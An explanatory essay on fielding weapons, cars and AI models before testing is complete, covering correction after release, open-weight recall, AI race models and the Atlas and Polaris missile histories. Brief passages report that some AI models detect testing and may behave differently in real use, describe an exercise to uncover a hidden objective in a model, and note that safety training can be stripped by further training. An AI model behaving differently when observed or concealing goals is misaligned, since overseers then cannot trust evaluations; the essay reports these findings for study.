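# Fielding AI systems before they are complete: competitive pressure and correction after release

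## What it means to field a system before it is complete

Early fielding means putting a system into real use before its makers have finished developing or testing it. Armed forces have done it with missiles, aircraft and air defence batteries, carmakers with driver assistance, and software companies with chatbots and other forms of artificial intelligence (AI). The motive is usually fear that a rival will field a system first. Faults then appear in use, and the makers repair them if they can. Post-release correction is any change after fielding that removes a fault or limits its harm, from a software update to a withdrawal from service.

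Almost no complex system is ever free of faults, so a practical definition of a "complete" system is one that has finished the development work and trials its maker or buyer planned in advance. For large American weapon programs, the plan has legal force. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, a major program may not move beyond small early production batches until it has completed initial operational test and evaluation, the formal trials of whether a weapon works in the conditions of its use. Computer simulation alone does not count. The Defense Department may still decide to put the weapon into operational use before the decision on full production, but its test director must then report on the tests to Congress as soon as practicable. DOT&E (2010), the Pentagon office that independently judges whether new weapons work, calls these documents Early Fielding Reports, and that year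 it delivered one on the Littoral Combat Ship, a class of small warship.

The Navy also fielded a new version of its Mk 48 torpedo before finishing early tests of it, as Defense Daily reported in *DOT&E Says Navy Fielded New Torpedo Mods Before Testing Ended*. Some programs use a separate route, the middle tier of acquisition, to field weapons faster by bypassing traditional steps, as Military Times explains in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). A company that releases a chatbot often writes its own test plan and can cut it short without telling anyone, which makes it much harder for outsiders to find out which tests it skipped.

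A related term is concurrency, which means developing, testing and producing a system at the same time instead of in sequence. Glass (1988), in *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production*, a study for the US Congress's budget office, measured it as the share of initial operational testing that was scheduled to finish after production was approved. The figure was 100 percent for the Harpoon missile and zero for the F/A-18 aircraft. Concurrency makes early fielding tempting, because units that look usable accumulate during testing, but it does not always lead to early fielding. The US Army bought 146 DIVAD anti-aircraft guns from a program that had begun production well before testing was over. The tests raised doubts about the gun, especially at long range, and the program ended in August 1985.

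### What early fielding is not

Finished products get updates too. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's joint AI office, describes how the Air Force used to upgrade its command software. New versions came in blocks every couple of years, and each block went through development tests, operational tests and then fielding in steps. Both the version in service and its replacement had passed their trials before release. When a system is fielded early, updates fix problems the makers should have found before release. This distinction is less clear for AI, which Shanahan expects to be updated within hours or days and wants tested throughout its life. One can still ask whether the makers had finished the tests they planned for a given version when they released it.

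A medical trial also exposes people to a product of uncertain safety, but the participants have agreed to take part, and somebody watches for harm and can stop the trial. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper on how AI companies might respond to dangerous faults, cites the COVID-19 trials that AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and Eli Lilly paused after participants fell ill. An investigator who sees such an illness must report it to the company, which must tell the regulator and an independent safety board. If the trial pauses, the board investigates and recommends whether to restart it. Soldiers and motorists who receive an unfinished system often have not given comparable consent, and bystanders have given none. A limited release, in which a small, chosen group gets the system first, is closer to a trial if the group knows what it is testing and someone counts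 the failures.

Early fielding also differs from fielding a system known to be unsafe. A commander or company that releases a system after tests have revealed a serious fault accepts a known danger, whereas one that releases a system before anyone has run the tests doesn't know what the danger is. A fault that neither tests nor ordinary use has yet revealed is a hidden fault. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned of such faults in June 2026, saying that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", as Breaking Defense reported in *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The warning followed deep staff cuts at DOT&E. That office's oversight list shrank from 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

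The distinction between fielding an untested system and knowingly fielding a faulty one excuses less than it seems to, because whoever skips a test has chosen not to know its result. The distinction no longer applies once the owners learn of a fault and keep the system in use without correcting it.

### From release to repair

Correction after release is a cycle that can break at any step. The makers release a version, people use it, someone detects a fault, engineers diagnose and repair it, the makers send the repair to the units in use, and people keep using them.

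When a system is released to everyone on the same day, everyone is exposed to its faults before anyone can report them. Use reveals only the faults that actual conditions bring out, so the owners of a weapon that sits in its launcher for years without a target learn very little about it.

Problems are hard to detect after release, especially in AI systems. For *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected the views of about 200 outside experts and of staff from more than ten federal agencies on behalf of the US standards institute, NIST. According to the paper, tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, and an AI system may respond differently to the same input on two occasions, so a user who sees one bad answer cannot tell whether it is part of a pattern. Some models have detected that they were being tested, so they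 may behave differently in real use. The developer, the firm that hosts the model and the firm that builds a product on it each hold only part of the information. Workshop participants were unsure where to report bad model behaviour, and one complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Competitive pressure encourages firms to release early and also discourages them from spending on oversight afterwards.

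Detection time is the time from fielding a system until someone recognises a fault in it. An unread complaint in a support queue does not count as recognition.

People may detect a problem in a system and still fail to diagnose it. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which several teams had to discover a hidden objective in a model. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed. Customers and outside researchers usually lack it too.

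O'Brien and colleagues separate containment, which stops harm from spreading, from remediation, which removes the cause. Closing the account of a user who is designing a pathogen with a model's help is containment. It fails if the design is already in circulation, and repairing the model later will not retrieve it. Remediation takes longer and carries its own risk, because a repair can introduce a new fault or revive an old one, which engineers call a regression. The repair therefore needs testing too, often under more pressure than before the original release.

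The last step in correcting a fault is distributing the repair. According to GAO, the US road safety regulator reported in 2021 that 69 percent of the passenger vehicles recalled in 2018 had been repaired, so nearly a third still had the defects about three years after manufacturers recognised them. Repair time, the time from recognising a fault until the units in use are corrected, can therefore be short for most owners, while others may never get the repair.

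### Correcting hardware, software and trained models

In hardware, correction means retrofit, the physical rework of units that already exist. Someone has to make the new part, bring each unit to a workshop or send a technician to it, and keep the unit out of service in the meantime. Glass describes retrofits as often expensive and slow, even when the fault is minor. A concurrent program makes the problem worse by producing more faulty units while tests are still finding faults.

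Conventional software is easier to correct. A program is a list of instructions that people wrote, so a programmer who finds that it charges a tax twice can look for the instruction responsible, change it, test the result and release the new version. If the devices running the program have a data connection, the maker can send the change as an over-the-air update, without a workshop visit. If the new version proves worse, the maker can restore the earlier one, which is called a rollback. This is one reason companies feel able to release early.

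A trained AI model does not resemble either very closely. It consists of a large file of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. In a chatbot, the program turns the user's text into numbers and passes these through many layers of calculation, where the weights determine how strongly each value affects the next. The result is a set of scores for what the next fragment of text should be. Developers set the weights through training, not by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by over 100 experts, explains that training exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. Developers then refine the model's behaviour in further rounds, partly by rewarding the outputs they want.

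Behaviour such as inventing a source or flattering the user comes from a great many weights in such a file acting together. The same weights contribute to other behaviour, some of it useful, so engineers usually cannot trace a model's fault to a line of code, and training against one fault may change something else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood. The software around the model, including the chat window and the connections to other programs, is conventional, and its faults are ordinary bugs.

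OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives an unusually full account of one correction, partly because the fault was harmless. In November 2025, after the model GPT-5.1 launched, staff found that ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" 175 percent more often than before, but they were not alarmed. Some months later GPT-5.4 showed the habit more strongly. A second analysis found that two thirds of the uses of the word were in answers written in an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for only 2.5 percent of all answers. The habit came from training, where a reward meant to encourage the nerdy style had favoured answers that mentioned such creatures in 76 percent of the datasets that staff examined. It then spread to answers outside that personality, probably in part because the model's own text was reused as training material.

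OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it also overused the word "goblin". Engineers therefore added a standing instruction to Codex, the company's programming tool, to suppress the word. The model itself had not changed, as OpenAI showed by publishing a command that removes the instruction. The correction took months even though a computer can count how often a word appears, and most faults that matter are harder to count.

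The corrections in the account include a changed instruction, a withdrawn feature, and changes to training that would take full effect only in later models. O'Brien and colleagues had drawn up a wider list in September 2023, when GPT-4 was a leading model and there was little public work on what to do after release. They wrote for developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time.

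| Type of correction | Examples from the 2023 list |
|---|---|
| Restrictions on users | Blocking particular people or groups; keeping access open only for approved users |
| Limits on frequency | A cap on prompts per hour, on the number of users or on the applications built on the model |
| Limits on capabilities or features | Filters that catch dangerous outputs; a shorter span of text that the model can take into account; further training against a capability |
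| Limits on use | A ban on high-stakes applications; no web browsing or other tools |
| Shutdown | Removal from the market; cutting the power; destruction of the model |

Most of these measures restrict what people can do with a model without changing its weights, so they are quick but mainly contain the problem. Retraining changes the model itself, but the paper notes that training on human feedback steers a model away from dangerous outputs without directly removing the capability behind them. Rollback helps only if the earlier version lacks the fault, which may be unclear in an emergency. Shutdown stops the harm most surely but becomes more disruptive as other firms build on the model. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many others depended on either. All of these measures require the developer to control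 access, so the paper leaves out models that anyone can download, for which its restrictions would be largely unenforceable.

### Why released weights cannot come back

Some developers publish a model's weights. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines, change it and share it without contacting the developer again. Taking down the download page doesn't affect existing copies, so a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can't recall them afterwards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of open-weight releases. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, a company that has released open models itself, which gives their admission some weight.

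Nearly every step of the correction cycle is harder when a model's weights can be downloaded. The developer cannot observe use, and so may never detect a fault or a misuse. A repaired version helps only those who choose to install it. In a recall, a car manufacturer can write to registered owners, but no comparable register exists for downloaded weights. The safeguards are also easier to remove. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who found that additional training typically lays a thin "wrapper" over a model's capabilities, and that a little more training can revive what the wrapper hides. Anyone with the skill and the computing power can do this further training on a downloaded model.

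Releasing a model's weights openly also has advantages for correction. Independent researchers can examine the weights and find faults that the developer missed, and users can adapt their own copies without waiting for an update. Tse and colleagues acknowledge these benefits but still conclude that developers should set the triggers for safety measures more conservatively before an open release, because few measures remain available afterwards. This advice is awkward for a developer in a hurry, since it means doing the most testing before the releases that are hardest to correct.

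### Questions for every case

The same questions apply to a missile, a car or a chatbot fielded before it is complete. What had its makers left undone when they fielded it? Skipping a test, running it too late and ignoring its result are different failings. Which rival did they fear, and was that rival as close as they thought? Did they find the fault through their own monitoring, or did they learn of it from a customer, a journalist or an accident? How long did they take to detect the fault, and how long to repair it? The two times should be measured separately, because a company that fixes in a day a fault it took a year to notice has still exposed people to it for a year. Who bore the harm in the meantime, the people who decided to release early or people who had no say in the decision?

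## Why rivals release early

Developers also have reasons for releasing early that are unrelated to competition. OpenAI follows a policy it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing each system while it is still fairly weak, watching what people do with it, and using the lessons to build the next one. The company initially held back GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared malicious uses. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that holding back made sense if artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do all intellectual work at least as well as people, was going to arrive in one leap. The company now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, so it sees learning from the current one as the way to make the next one safe.

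### The case for learning from use

A company's staff can only test for the uses they think of, and the public will try many others. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* says that real use helped the company write finer rules, which forbid dangerous behaviour and still allow helpful work. According to OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a gradual transition also gives people and governments time to understand the systems, adapt the economy and pass regulations while the stakes are still fairly low. A developer that kept its work private for five years and then released the result would spare the public the early faults, but everyone would have to adjust all at once.

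Delay also harms the people a system would protect. OpenAI's *Our principles* gives the example of cybersecurity. As models get better at it, the company wants to use them quickly to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure. Further testing leaves defenders without those models for longer. An army under missile attack could make the same case for using an untested interceptor, since it may have no other.

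The obvious objection is that a developer can learn from use without matching a rival's timetable. It can finish its planned tests, start with a limited release, and learn just as much as it would have by launching in the same week as a competitor. Miles Brundage, who used to head policy research at OpenAI, objected to the company's argument on related grounds. Fortune (2025) reported that he thought the argument subtly tipped the company towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Such evidence is hard to get before release, particularly for a developer that has cut its tests short.

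*OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, considers another complaint, that each advance leaves society less time to prepare. It describes a hypothetical oil company that invents a new fuel, brings the flooding of the world's cities forward by years, and publishes a nice statement about it. OpenAI replies that people prepare better when they have actual systems to study, so a year with weak AI in use is more useful than a year without it. A developer can add that if it held back, its rivals would still release their systems, and the public would use those instead, perhaps from a company that had tested less.

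The case for correcting faults after release holds only if developers learn from one release before the next. That did not happen with ChatGPT's goblins, which reappeared in GPT-5.5. The argument also supports gradual release much better than it supports skipping tests. Real use can reveal faults that a laboratory would miss, but developers do not need the public to find faults that a planned test would have caught.

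### What a close rival does to safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the fear of a rival mathematically. In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team therefore does not mind who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

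Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without tempting the second team to overtake. If the leader's safety is s, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would also be its chance of success. If it stays behind, it can expect (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. It therefore stays behind as long as s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ/e. The winner's safety is thus Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. If e = 1 and the lead is 0.3, the risk of disaster is 70 percent. Halving the enmity reduces the risk to 40 percent.

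The model's formulas also give the average risk over all possible random assignments of capability. For µ = 2, the averages are as follows.

| Race | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams never makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities usually adds danger too, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut its precautions. But when teams know only their own capabilities, the weak ones take the risks, and a weak team rarely wins in a large field. Extra teams can then reduce the danger if µ, the importance of capability relative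 to risk-taking, is high enough. When both µ and enmity (e) are low, the race can also be safer if teams know each other's capabilities than if they know only their own.

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the competitor with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds chance. Its two states face the same trade-off, in which each unit of safety reduces performance by one unit, but better performance only improves the odds of winning. The size of that improvement depends on m, the decisiveness of the race. If the states perform at k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)). At m = 0 the two states are equally likely to win, and as m grows the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

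Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because developers gain from cutting a precaution only if a small lead matters a lot. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing their results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, the American government had begun to spend heavily, and safety received less attention relative to speed. They also quote Albert Einstein, who later said with regret that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail. Believing that a rival is close affects a developer in the same way whether or not the belief is true.

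Luck also changes the effect of information. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. In one simulation of two hostile states, public knowledge was safer until m reached about 6 and more dangerous above that. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser tries out its technology too, as competing companies generally do. Each state then controls only part of the total risk, so it gains less from its own precautions and takes fewer.

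A developer that is slightly behind may be more dangerous than one that has caught up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race over time in which a state can wait until it understands a technology better. In the model, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. A very hostile laggard that is nearly as capable as the leader gambles on the technology while still behind, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

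All of these results follow from assumptions about how rivals reason, but expert opinion points the same way. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI, and competitive dynamics tied for the most severe. The experts put the chance that competitive dynamics would cause catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths, within five years at 16.6 percent if governments and companies carried on as they were, and below 10 percent with practical countermeasures. These figures are averages of people's beliefs, and nobody can check them against a record of past catastrophes.

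### How people behave in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put real people into such a race. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338. Participants competed in pairs, each playing a company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more immediately. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, but might then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the player's share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

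Participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent when it was 60 or 90 percent. The data did not support two predictions the researchers had made before collecting it: that participants would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, and that a person's general appetite for risk, measured with a separate gamble, would affect their choices.

The rival's previous choice mattered most. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. The researchers looked for it after their predictions had failed, and it depends on the players' previous choices. When both had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This was statistically significant in one full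 version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction.

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how they would have behaved without one. The setback also affected only the player who took the risk. A company that releases a faulty product bears only part of the harm, while its customers and bystanders bear the rest, so it has less reason to be careful than these players had.

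### Military haste without an arms race

Armed forces can field AI systems too early without being in an arms race. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) uses a common definition of an arms race, in which rivals increase their military spending abnormally fast, by more than 10 percent a year. Military AI did not come close to meeting that definition. One estimate put the Pentagon's spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, nevertheless expects a "race to the bottom" on safety. The belief that a competitor is about to field a system first can lead a force to rush testing, even if its spending does not rise.

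Armed forces also have a strong incentive not to field systems too early. Commanders want weapons they can trust, and a weapon that fails in battle or hits its own side is worse than useless. Military specifications often demand equipment that is tougher than its commercial equivalent, even if that makes it heavier or harder to use. Scharre takes this incentive seriously and thinks that, without competition, armed forces might manage the risks of AI more or less satisfactorily.

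He gives several reasons why the incentive may not be enough. Armed forces are used to accidents, which accounted for nearly 32 percent of the deaths of American service members between 2006 and 2020. Nobody knows the accident rate of a new technology in advance, and an organisation under pressure may persuade itself that the rate is low. In peacetime, armed forces also get little direct feedback on how their equipment would perform against an enemy. Slow procurement does not protect them either, since a program can take decades and still rush its tests, as the V-22 and F-35 programs did. His argument suggests that officials who warn of an AI arms race to speed up their own side may encourage the other side to cut its tests as well.

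### When repair is cheap

In the race models a disaster is final and nobody can repair the winning system, but commercial software can be repaired after release. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) models a firm that can release a product with bugs and patch it later. Writing a patch costs about the same for a thousand customers as for a hundred million, because copying it costs almost nothing. The larger the market, the more reason the firm has to release early with more bugs and patch them later. A manufacturer of physical goods must pay to repair each unit, so in the model the size of its market doesn't affect quality.

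*Sell First, Fix Later* also finds that a software monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society as a whole. The wait harms customers, some of whom would rather have the buggy version sooner. The paper's 2003 working version adds a competitor. The firm whose product is worth more to customers then always releases earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs at first and more spending on patches. So competition can push a firm to release earlier and leave its customers better off. That conclusion depends on patches fixing the faults, and it is less comforting when a fault injures people who never bought the product.

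A simple inequality brings these considerations together. Suppose that a developer gains v for each day by which it brings a release forward, and that it can release d days early by skipping its remaining tests. With probability p the system has a fault that those tests would have caught. The fault does harm worth h per day until someone has found and repaired it, and the developer bears a share a of that harm. If it cares only about its own balance, it releases early when

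v × d > a × p × h × (detection time + repair time).

To illustrate with invented numbers, let v be $1 million, d 60 days, p 0.1, h $5 million and a 0.2. Early release is worth $60 million to the developer, and its expected share of the harm is $100,000 a day. It therefore releases early unless it expects detection and repair to take more than 600 days. If it had to bear all of the harm (a = 1), that threshold would fall to 120 days. The next table shows how the choice changes with detection and repair times.

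| Share of harm (a) | Detection time | Repair time | Developer's expected cost | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 500 days | 150 days | $65 million | Wait |
| 0.2 | 500 days | 5 days | $50.5 million | Release early |
| 0.2 | 700 days | 5 days | $70.5 million | Wait |
| 1 | 100 days | 5 days | $52.5 million | Release early |
| 1 | 500 days | 5 days | $252.5 million | Wait |

Faster repair leads the first developer to release early, even though the fault still goes unnoticed for 500 days. Other people then bear an expected $202 million of harm, and the developer bears $50.5 million. Slow detection ought to make a developer more cautious, as it does in the third row, but only if the developer expects it. A company knows from experience how quickly it can send out a patch, but it has much less idea how long an unnoticed fault will stay hidden. If it guesses 100 days when the truth is 700,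 it will release early by mistake.

A rival affects v, the cost to the developer of each day of delay. If a competitor's launch would double v, the break-even point in the first case doubles to 1,200 days. The share a depends on law, reputation and who runs the product. *Patching the Cloud*, a later study of the same kind of choice, starts from the observation that a vendor that runs software on its own servers bears more of the cost of defects than one whose customers run it.

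The inequality leaves out two benefits of releasing early. Users gain from having the product sooner, as Arora and colleagues argue. Early release also sooner reveals faults that only real use can expose, as OpenAI argues, and those faults would appear after a later release too. But the inequality also understates the case for waiting, because it assumes that every unit in use gets the repair, which is not true of downloaded model weights.

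## The Atlas and Polaris missiles, 1954 to 1966

Atlas was the first American intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket built to carry a nuclear warhead more than 5,000 miles. To get it quickly, the Air Force made concurrency a deliberate management method and applied it to the missile's bases as well.

The Air Force had been slow to want such a missile. In 1948, to save money, it cancelled the project that later became Atlas. Between 1951 and 1954 Atlas received $26.2 million, while two winged missiles, Snark and Navaho, received $226 million and $248 million. Bair (2003), in *An Examination of Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Development Within the United States*, attributes the change of course mainly to civilians. Trevor Gardner, an official in the office of the Secretary of the Air Force, set up a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann and filled it with people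 who already favoured ballistic missiles. In February 1954 the committee recommended speeding up Atlas and said the missile could be in service by 1960.

The Soviet threat soon came to look urgent. In the summer of 1957 American radar in Turkey tracked the first successful flight of a Soviet ICBM, and in October the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, was warning officials that a surprise attack could destroy as many as 85 percent of America's strategic bombers on the ground. According to Bair, the missile program was already working at full effort, so Sputnik could not speed it up. Sputnik mainly affected how many missiles the country bought. The original plan was for 20 to 30 ICBMs, and the force eventually grew to nearly 1,000.

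The Soviet Union flew an ICBM before the United States did, but it did not build the large force that Americans feared. By September 1961 American intelligence estimated that it had only 10 to 25 ICBM launchers.

### How Schriever's organisation handled changes

General Bernard Schriever ran the missile program with almost complete authority. He reported directly to the Secretary of the Air Force and could take an urgent problem as far as the president. In November 1955 the Defense Department approved a plan that let the program bypass many of the Air Force's intermediate reviews.

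Butz's *The USAF Missile Program, A Triumph of Orderly Engineering* (May 1964) describes how separate teams designed and tested most parts of a missile at the same time. Each part had to be ready for a test flight on a fixed date, sometimes set years ahead. The launch sites, ground equipment and trained crews had their own deadlines. Working in parallel saved time, but one late discovery could disrupt a great deal of other work. If a fuel pump vibrated more than its designers had promised, engineers might have to alter the engine, the missile's structure and even the warhead.

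Schriever's organisation therefore took over many decisions that had traditionally belonged to manufacturers. Together with Ramo-Wooldridge, a contractor that provided technical direction, it treated each missile and its ground equipment as a single system. When a part needed changing, staff worked out how each possible change would affect the other parts, the cost and the schedule, and chose the best one. Butz says these procedures grew into PERT, a planning technique that maps how tasks depend on each other to predict which delays will hold up the whole project. Historians usually credit PERT to the Navy's Polaris office, but both programs faced the same difficulty in coordinating interdependent tasks.

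Atlas was also an easier case for concurrency than it might seem, because Schriever was mostly combining technologies that engineers already understood. The engines came from Navaho and had almost reached their final form before work began on the three-engine missile. Butz thought that the program as a whole had needed very little new research. The Air Force also developed a second missile, Titan, in case Atlas failed.

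### Did concurrency work?

About six months before Atlas was due to enter service, a fifth missile in a row failed in a test flight. The Air Force kept going and put the first Atlas on alert in California in September 1959. By comparison, the F-102 fighter took ten years from concept to completion, even though the Air Force already had jet fighters when work on it began.

Butz concluded that "concurrency worked". He was technical editor of a magazine published by the Air Force Association, which supports the service, so his verdict reflects opinion close to the Air Force and is not an official evaluation. His best evidence is that the first Atlas squadron was operational little more than five years after design began, when von Neumann's committee had expected an ICBM to take six to eight. The missiles also carried heavier warheads farther and more accurately than anyone had predicted in 1954.

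The reliability record is less impressive. Butz put the cumulative success rate of ICBM test firings at better than 60 percent, so as many as four in ten had failed. That figure includes early development flights, and reliability had improved since, so a missile on alert in 1964 may have been more reliable than the figure suggests. But test conditions could also make the missiles look more reliable than they were. Butz gave no figures for how many missiles were ready to launch on an ordinary day, or for the cost of reworking those already built. He treated the reliability of the whole force as a separate question and a matter of judgement.

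Strategic Air Command, which operated the bombers and ICBMs, worried about whether test results would hold for missiles at operational sites. Anderson (1960), in *What Reliability Means to SAC*, spoke for its headquarters at a conference of engineers five months after the first Atlas went on alert. He said the command still had no permission to launch a missile from an operational site. It could fire missiles only from test ranges in Florida and California, and he doubted that the results would apply to a missile based in Wyoming. He also complained that people made "gross extrapolations" from development tests when they planned for war.

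Small samples made the problem worse. Anderson gave the example of ten test firings, of which five succeed. At 80 percent confidence, the true reliability could be anywhere from 27 to 73 percent. If the planner wanted 95 percent confidence, the range would be just as wide even after ten more firings with the same success rate.

This uncertainty increases the number of missiles assigned to each target. In another of Anderson's examples, which he stressed did not use real Atlas data, 8 of 20 missiles work in tests. A cautious planner assumes that the true reliability may be as low as 25 percent, and therefore assigns ten missiles to each target to be about 95 percent sure of destroying it. If enough further tests showed that the reliability was 40 percent, the planner would need only six.

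Anderson warned that improving a missile already in the field was usually expensive and complicated, and that commanders had to weigh that cost against the cost of a new model. The Air Force soon chose new models. It took the last Atlas off alert in 1965, less than six years after the first went on alert, and relied increasingly on Minuteman, a solid-fuelled missile that was much easier to maintain.

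However, Atlas's short life is weak evidence against concurrency, since the missile went out of service largely because a better kind had arrived. The Air Force used the same method for Minuteman, and a direct descendant of that missile was still on alert when Bair wrote in 2003. Concurrency gave the United States an ICBM sooner, but its operators could not establish how reliable it was. That trade-off may have been sensible given the Soviet force Americans imagined in 1957, but it was much harder to justify given the force that existed in 1961.

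### The fault in the Polaris warhead

The Navy's Special Projects Office, led by Admiral William Raborn, also moved quickly. It took the submarine-launched missile Polaris from paper studies to deployment in four years, and USS George Washington carried the first missiles to sea in November 1960. The naval history blog Naval Gazing describes the first model, Polaris A1, as in many ways a prototype rushed into service. Its range was 1,200 nautical miles instead of the 1,500 the Navy wanted, and insiders expected electrical problems to make it unreliable.

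The most serious fault was in the warhead, the W47, which the weapons laboratory at Livermore in California had designed. A nuclear warhead contains ordinary high explosive that starts the nuclear reaction. A warhead is called one-point safe if it produces no significant nuclear explosion when an accident sets off that explosive at a single point. When Livermore tested the W47 for this, shortly before the United States and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear testing in 1958, it exploded with the force of about 100 tons of TNT.

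The moratorium, which lasted until 1961, stopped Livermore from running the tests it needed to develop a safer design. The laboratory instead added a mechanical device to prevent a nuclear explosion until the warhead was armed. Arming the warhead was supposed to move the device out of the way.

Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987), giving Livermore's side in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability*, write that the designers had every confidence in the W47 because devices similar to the one in it had worked in other weapons. But during the moratorium nobody could explode a W47 fitted with the device, and no such warhead had yet spent years in storage.

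While the warheads were in storage, corrosion inside them gradually affected the mechanism. Engineers examined a sample and found many warheads in which it would not finish arming; these would have been duds. Miller and colleagues write that, judging by the sample, "a large fraction" of all W47s were affected, and that the number was rising as the warheads aged.

Encyclopedias often say, without giving a source, that 75 percent of the higher-yield W47 warheads were defective in 1966. They also cite a 1994 article by John Harvey and Stefan Michalowski for an estimate that 50 to 75 percent of the warheads would have failed. Livermore's account confirms that the fault was widespread but gives no percentage or date. How long the fault went undetected is therefore uncertain too, but it could have been as long as six years if the encyclopedias have the year right.

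Engineers found no practical way to repair the mechanism. They replaced the warhead's primary, the part whose nuclear explosion sets off the rest, with one already known to be one-point safe. A nuclear test then confirmed that the new design worked. Naval Gazing dates the redesign to the late 1960s.

The W47 had other faults, and engineers found them in different ways.

| Fault | How engineers found it | Correction |
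|---|---|---|
| Corrosion of the nuclear material | Maintenance of stored warheads | A nuclear test to set an acceptable limit; removal of warheads beyond it |
| Vulnerability to the effects of missile defences | A test of nuclear effects | A modified design and a nuclear test to check it |
| A safety device that did not finish arming | Examination of a sample of warheads | A new primary and a nuclear test to check it |

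Miller and colleagues wrote their report to argue against tighter limits on nuclear testing, and they partly blame the moratorium for the trouble with the safety device. That is partly fair, since further tests might have produced a safe warhead without any such device. But the moratorium did not oblige the Navy to send Polaris to sea in 1960, and the government could have delayed the missile until Livermore had a design it could test. Engineers also found the fault without a nuclear explosion, by examining warheads, though they needed the nuclear test to check the replacement.

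During the moratorium, scientists reanalysed their data on the B28, an American nuclear bomb, and realised that they had not tested its one-point safety under the worst conditions. The Air Force suspended some bomber missions in Europe and drastically slowed deliveries. The scientists had data from an earlier test of a different, safer design, so they could switch production to it before the moratorium ended, but they had no such alternative ready for the W47.

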